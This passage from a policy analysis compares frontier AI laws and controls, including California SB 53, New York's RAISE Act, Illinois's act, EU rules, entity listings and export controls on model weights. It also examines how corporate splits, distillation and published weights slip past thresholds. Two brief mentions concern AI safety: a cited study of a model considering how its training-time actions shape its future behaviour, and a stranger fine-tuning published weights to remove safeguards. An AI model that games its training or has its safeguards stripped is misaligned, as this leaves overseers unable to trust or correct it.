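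New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 that brought most of it into line with California's law, SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) use the same two thresholds and take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 has no explicit limit of this kind.

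New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. This is the closest any of the state laws comes to a licence, but it is a weak one because the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of any company it applies to. Breaking the law's main safety and reporting duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million.

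In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual independent audits, and that the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds as the California and New York laws and starts the audits in 2028.

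Congress is still considering several bills. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group ARI, would cover a developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the state laws, it would let the federal government order a developer to stop dangerous work immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers face much the same uncertainty as Nvidia did when officials stopped and then allowed sales of the H20.

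| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the full duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
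| Illinois act | Takes effect January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| ARI | Proposal | At least 10²⁶ operations | At least $100 million spent on training |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Sample wording | None | More than $1 billion spent on research and development |

### A developer split into three affiliates

Suppose a holding company divides its AI business among three companies it fully owns. The research company invents methods and runs experiments. The training company trains one large model, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The deployment company sells access to the model in Europe and the United States.

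| Affiliate | AI research and development spending | Sales to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $500 million | None |
| Training | $450 million | None |
| Deployment | $150 million | $800 million |
| Total | $1.1 billion | $800 million |

An aggregation clause tells officials to add affiliates together. It makes no difference to some of the triggers and decides the result for others:

| Trigger | If officials count each affiliate alone | If they add the affiliates together |
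|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model is covered | The model is covered |
| State laws, basic duties | The training company is covered | The training company is covered |
| State laws, full duties | Nobody is covered, because the training company has no revenue | The training company is covered, with group revenue of $800 million |
| ARI | The training company is covered | The training company is covered |
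| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Nobody is covered, because no affiliate spends $1 billion | The group is covered, with spending of $1.1 billion |

Splitting a company doesn't change how many operations went into its model, so the EU's test doesn't need to combine affiliates. The state laws do add up affiliates' revenue, so the holding company gains nothing from this split. They define an affiliate by control, whereas BIS's Affiliates Rule uses 50 percent ownership. A company that controls a developer through a 49 percent stake is therefore an affiliate under the state laws.

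The sample wording from Ball and Ramakrishnan has no clause that counts related companies' spending together. They reply that courts already have ways to deal with a company that splits itself up to avoid the spending test, including the tests that labour and banking law use to treat related companies as one. They also think a split by one of the few companies at the frontier would be obvious. That is probably true of a famous American laboratory, but a less well-known company's connections can be hard to trace, as they were with Megaspeed's owners. Legislators could remove most of the doubt by adding "together with its affiliates" to the spending test.

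California's law has a less obvious gap when two companies split the training of one model. Suppose the training company stops after 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations and the research company does the remaining 0.5 × 10²⁶ as reinforcement learning. The finished model is a frontier model, because California counts both stages. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has done so. The clause on affiliates adds up their revenue, not their operations. Read literally, the law would not treat either company as a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading because it would defeat the law's purpose.

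New York avoids the problem by defining a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert". The two companies can then count as one developer that has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois bill has the same phrase. Casper and colleagues similarly define a developer to include separate legal entities in a formal partnership, so the test would also cover two unrelated companies that agreed to train one model together.

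State transparency duties apply when a frontier developer makes a new model available to a third party. Here the deployment company sells access but has trained nothing, and the company that trained the model has given it only to an affiliate. But if all three companies are acting in concert, New York can treat them as a single developer that trained the model and sold access to it.

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that since July 2026 the EU's AI Office alone has overseen AI systems built on a model from the same provider or a related one. A corporate group can no longer split oversight of its model and its chatbot between regulators by placing them in different subsidiaries.

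Naming the developer gives the worst result in this example. If BIS put only the training company on the Entity List, the other two affiliates could keep buying. Even the Affiliates Rule would not restrict them, because they are sister companies of the training company. To restrict all three companies, BIS would have to list the holding company and have the rule in force, or list each of the three.

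### Staff who leave

An aggregation clause doesn't cover former employees who start an independent company. Suppose 40 researchers leave a large developer, raise $2 billion and begin a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. California would treat their company as a frontier developer as soon as the run began. But the company would not owe the full duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, which might never happen if it sold nothing.

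A well-funded AI developer could easily fall below a revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without a product. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that a developer's affiliates may include major investors, so a rich backer's revenue could put such a company above the threshold. That would depend on whether the backer controls the company, and many investors in AI start-ups do not control them.

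A spending test fits new laboratories better. ARI's proposal would cover the 40 researchers' company once it had begun the run and spent $100 million on training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording includes planned spending, so it would apply immediately if the company planned to spend more than $1 billion in its first year, but not if the company spread the $2 billion evenly over three years.

New York's filing requirement gives officials some help in tracing successors. A large, privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. It must also file again when it transfers ownership of a model. Officials could use these filings to identify a company that took over a rival's model, much as Kharon used patents to connect AMIES with SMEE. A researcher who leaves with only the knowledge of a training method creates no such record. The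 original employer can protect its secrets through contracts and security, but compute and spending tests won't show where those secrets went.

### Distilled models and published weights

Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Suppose training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and training the student takes 5 × 10²⁴. The student is well below every legal threshold, even if it has kept much of the teacher's ability. Counting the operations used to generate the answers hardly changes the total. A teacher with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations to generate 10 billion tokens, a hundred-thousandth of what its training took.

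Casper and colleagues would also count the teacher's training, unless the developer got the teacher free from someone else. They point out that DeepSeek improved V3 by training it on the answers of a model in the R1 series, and that the reported $6 million did not include the cost of that teacher. DeepSeek also built R1 on V3's base model, so officials who counted each model's full history would need a rule to avoid counting the same work twice.

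The first version of New York's RAISE Act treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The amended version dropped this clause. The clause would have covered models like o1-mini that threshold tests miss, but also a hobbyist's tiny model trained on a few thousand chatbot answers. A better version might apply only to distilled models that keep most of the original model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities.

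A company-based law handles distillation well if the same company makes the teacher and student models, since the duties can apply to both. It does nothing about a small outsider that buys access to the teacher and collects its answers. The teacher's owner is better placed to notice this copying, because it can see which customers send millions of similar questions.

Published weights create a similar gap. A model's weights are its parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a stranger uses another 10²³ to remove its safeguards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. The stranger used 0.05 percent. California's definition of a frontier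 developer would exclude the stranger too, because somebody else did nearly all the training.

A lower limit would give the duties of a major developer to thousands of small companies that adapt published models for harmless purposes. Casper and colleagues would also leave out free resources that other people have published, because their costs are hard to trace and everyone can use them. As an exception, they suggest that officials count a half-finished model if the developer published it itself within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise the developer could publish a model at 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, download it again and start the count from zero.

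Once a model is published, none of these triggers can reliably reach anyone beyond the original developer. A government that wants to prevent misuse has to require tests before publication, because it cannot recall the weights afterwards. Some legislators already expect current thresholds to become inadequate. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

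### Developers on lists

BIS put Zhipu AI on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The countrywide control already stopped Zhipu from legally buying the best American chips, so the listing mainly cut it off from ordinary equipment and software, and from cautious suppliers.

The export-control listing did not stop Zhipu from developing models, though it may have slowed the company. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was still releasing new versions that autumn. In October, the safety laboratory Apollo Research published an analysis of one of them, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026).

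BIS listed another research organisation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, in March 2025. Governments have more often restricted Chinese developers' customers than the developers themselves. Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, and the Pentagon's 2026 listing of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent applies to its own purchases. These measures may protect official data or reduce sales, but they don't prevent a developer from obtaining chips or training a model.

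The same is true of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, an American developer, as a supply-chain risk in early 2026. The designation followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to the military and to defence contractors, and the company challenged it in court. It did not restrict Anthropic's chips, staff or research, and the company announced new models that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A lasting loss of customers could indirectly reduce the money a developer has for training.

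| Developer | Measure | What it restricted | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | Purchases of American goods, software and technology | Did not stop it, and nobody has measured any delay |
| DeepSeek | Bans on official devices, 2025 | Use by some governments | No direct limit |
| Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent | Pentagon list, June 2026 | The Pentagon's own purchasing | No direct limit |
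| Anthropic | Supply-chain risk designation, 2026 | Use in defence work | No direct limit |

A list can instead name the models that companies may use. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government before offering them in a country. They would confidentially disclose each model's training compute, data, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, much as employers do if they hire someone without permission to work.

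A developer could not avoid this requirement by creating a new company, because an unregistered model would have no legal commercial customers, whoever owned it. The government could also stop sales quickly by suspending a registration. Foreign developers would also have to register to enter the market. The requirement would be weak against developers who use a model only inside their own company, and against users of published weights, who have no supplier to ask about registration.

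### Models as exported goods

Governments have also tried to control models as goods. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, created a classification number, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Caputo describes this control as a ban on exporting such weights to American adversaries. The rule also divided countries into three tiers for chip exports. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met extra security requirements, and adversaries could get almost none.

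BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the 4E091 classification was never really tested. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS left companies unsure which parts of the rule were still valid until November 2026, when it formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091.

The export control on model weights, 4E091, would have been difficult to enforce. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and someone could copy them to another country in nine minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Customs officers would have nothing to inspect, and the thief or buyer would have the complete product. The rule might still have deterred a law-abiding company from placing its weights in a poorly protected data centre abroad. Now that 4E091 is gone, an American developer would probably still need a licence to send unpublished weights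 to Zhipu, because Zhipu is on the Entity List, but not to send them to most of Zhipu's unlisted customers.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese companies would need permission to install a restricted model on computers overseas, but foreign customers could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

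The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The exemption avoids trying to control files that anyone can download, but publishing a model early could also exempt it. The commerce ministry says that one of its aims is to prevent misuse, and it expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

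Both the American rule and the Chinese draft govern who may receive a model once it is trained. A developer could train a more dangerous model in its own country without applying for permission, as long as it kept the weights there. Export controls on weights can still slow the spread of a dangerous ability if the weights are secret, well guarded and hard to reproduce. They do much less once a foreign competitor can train an equally good model, or collect enough answers through an API to distil one.
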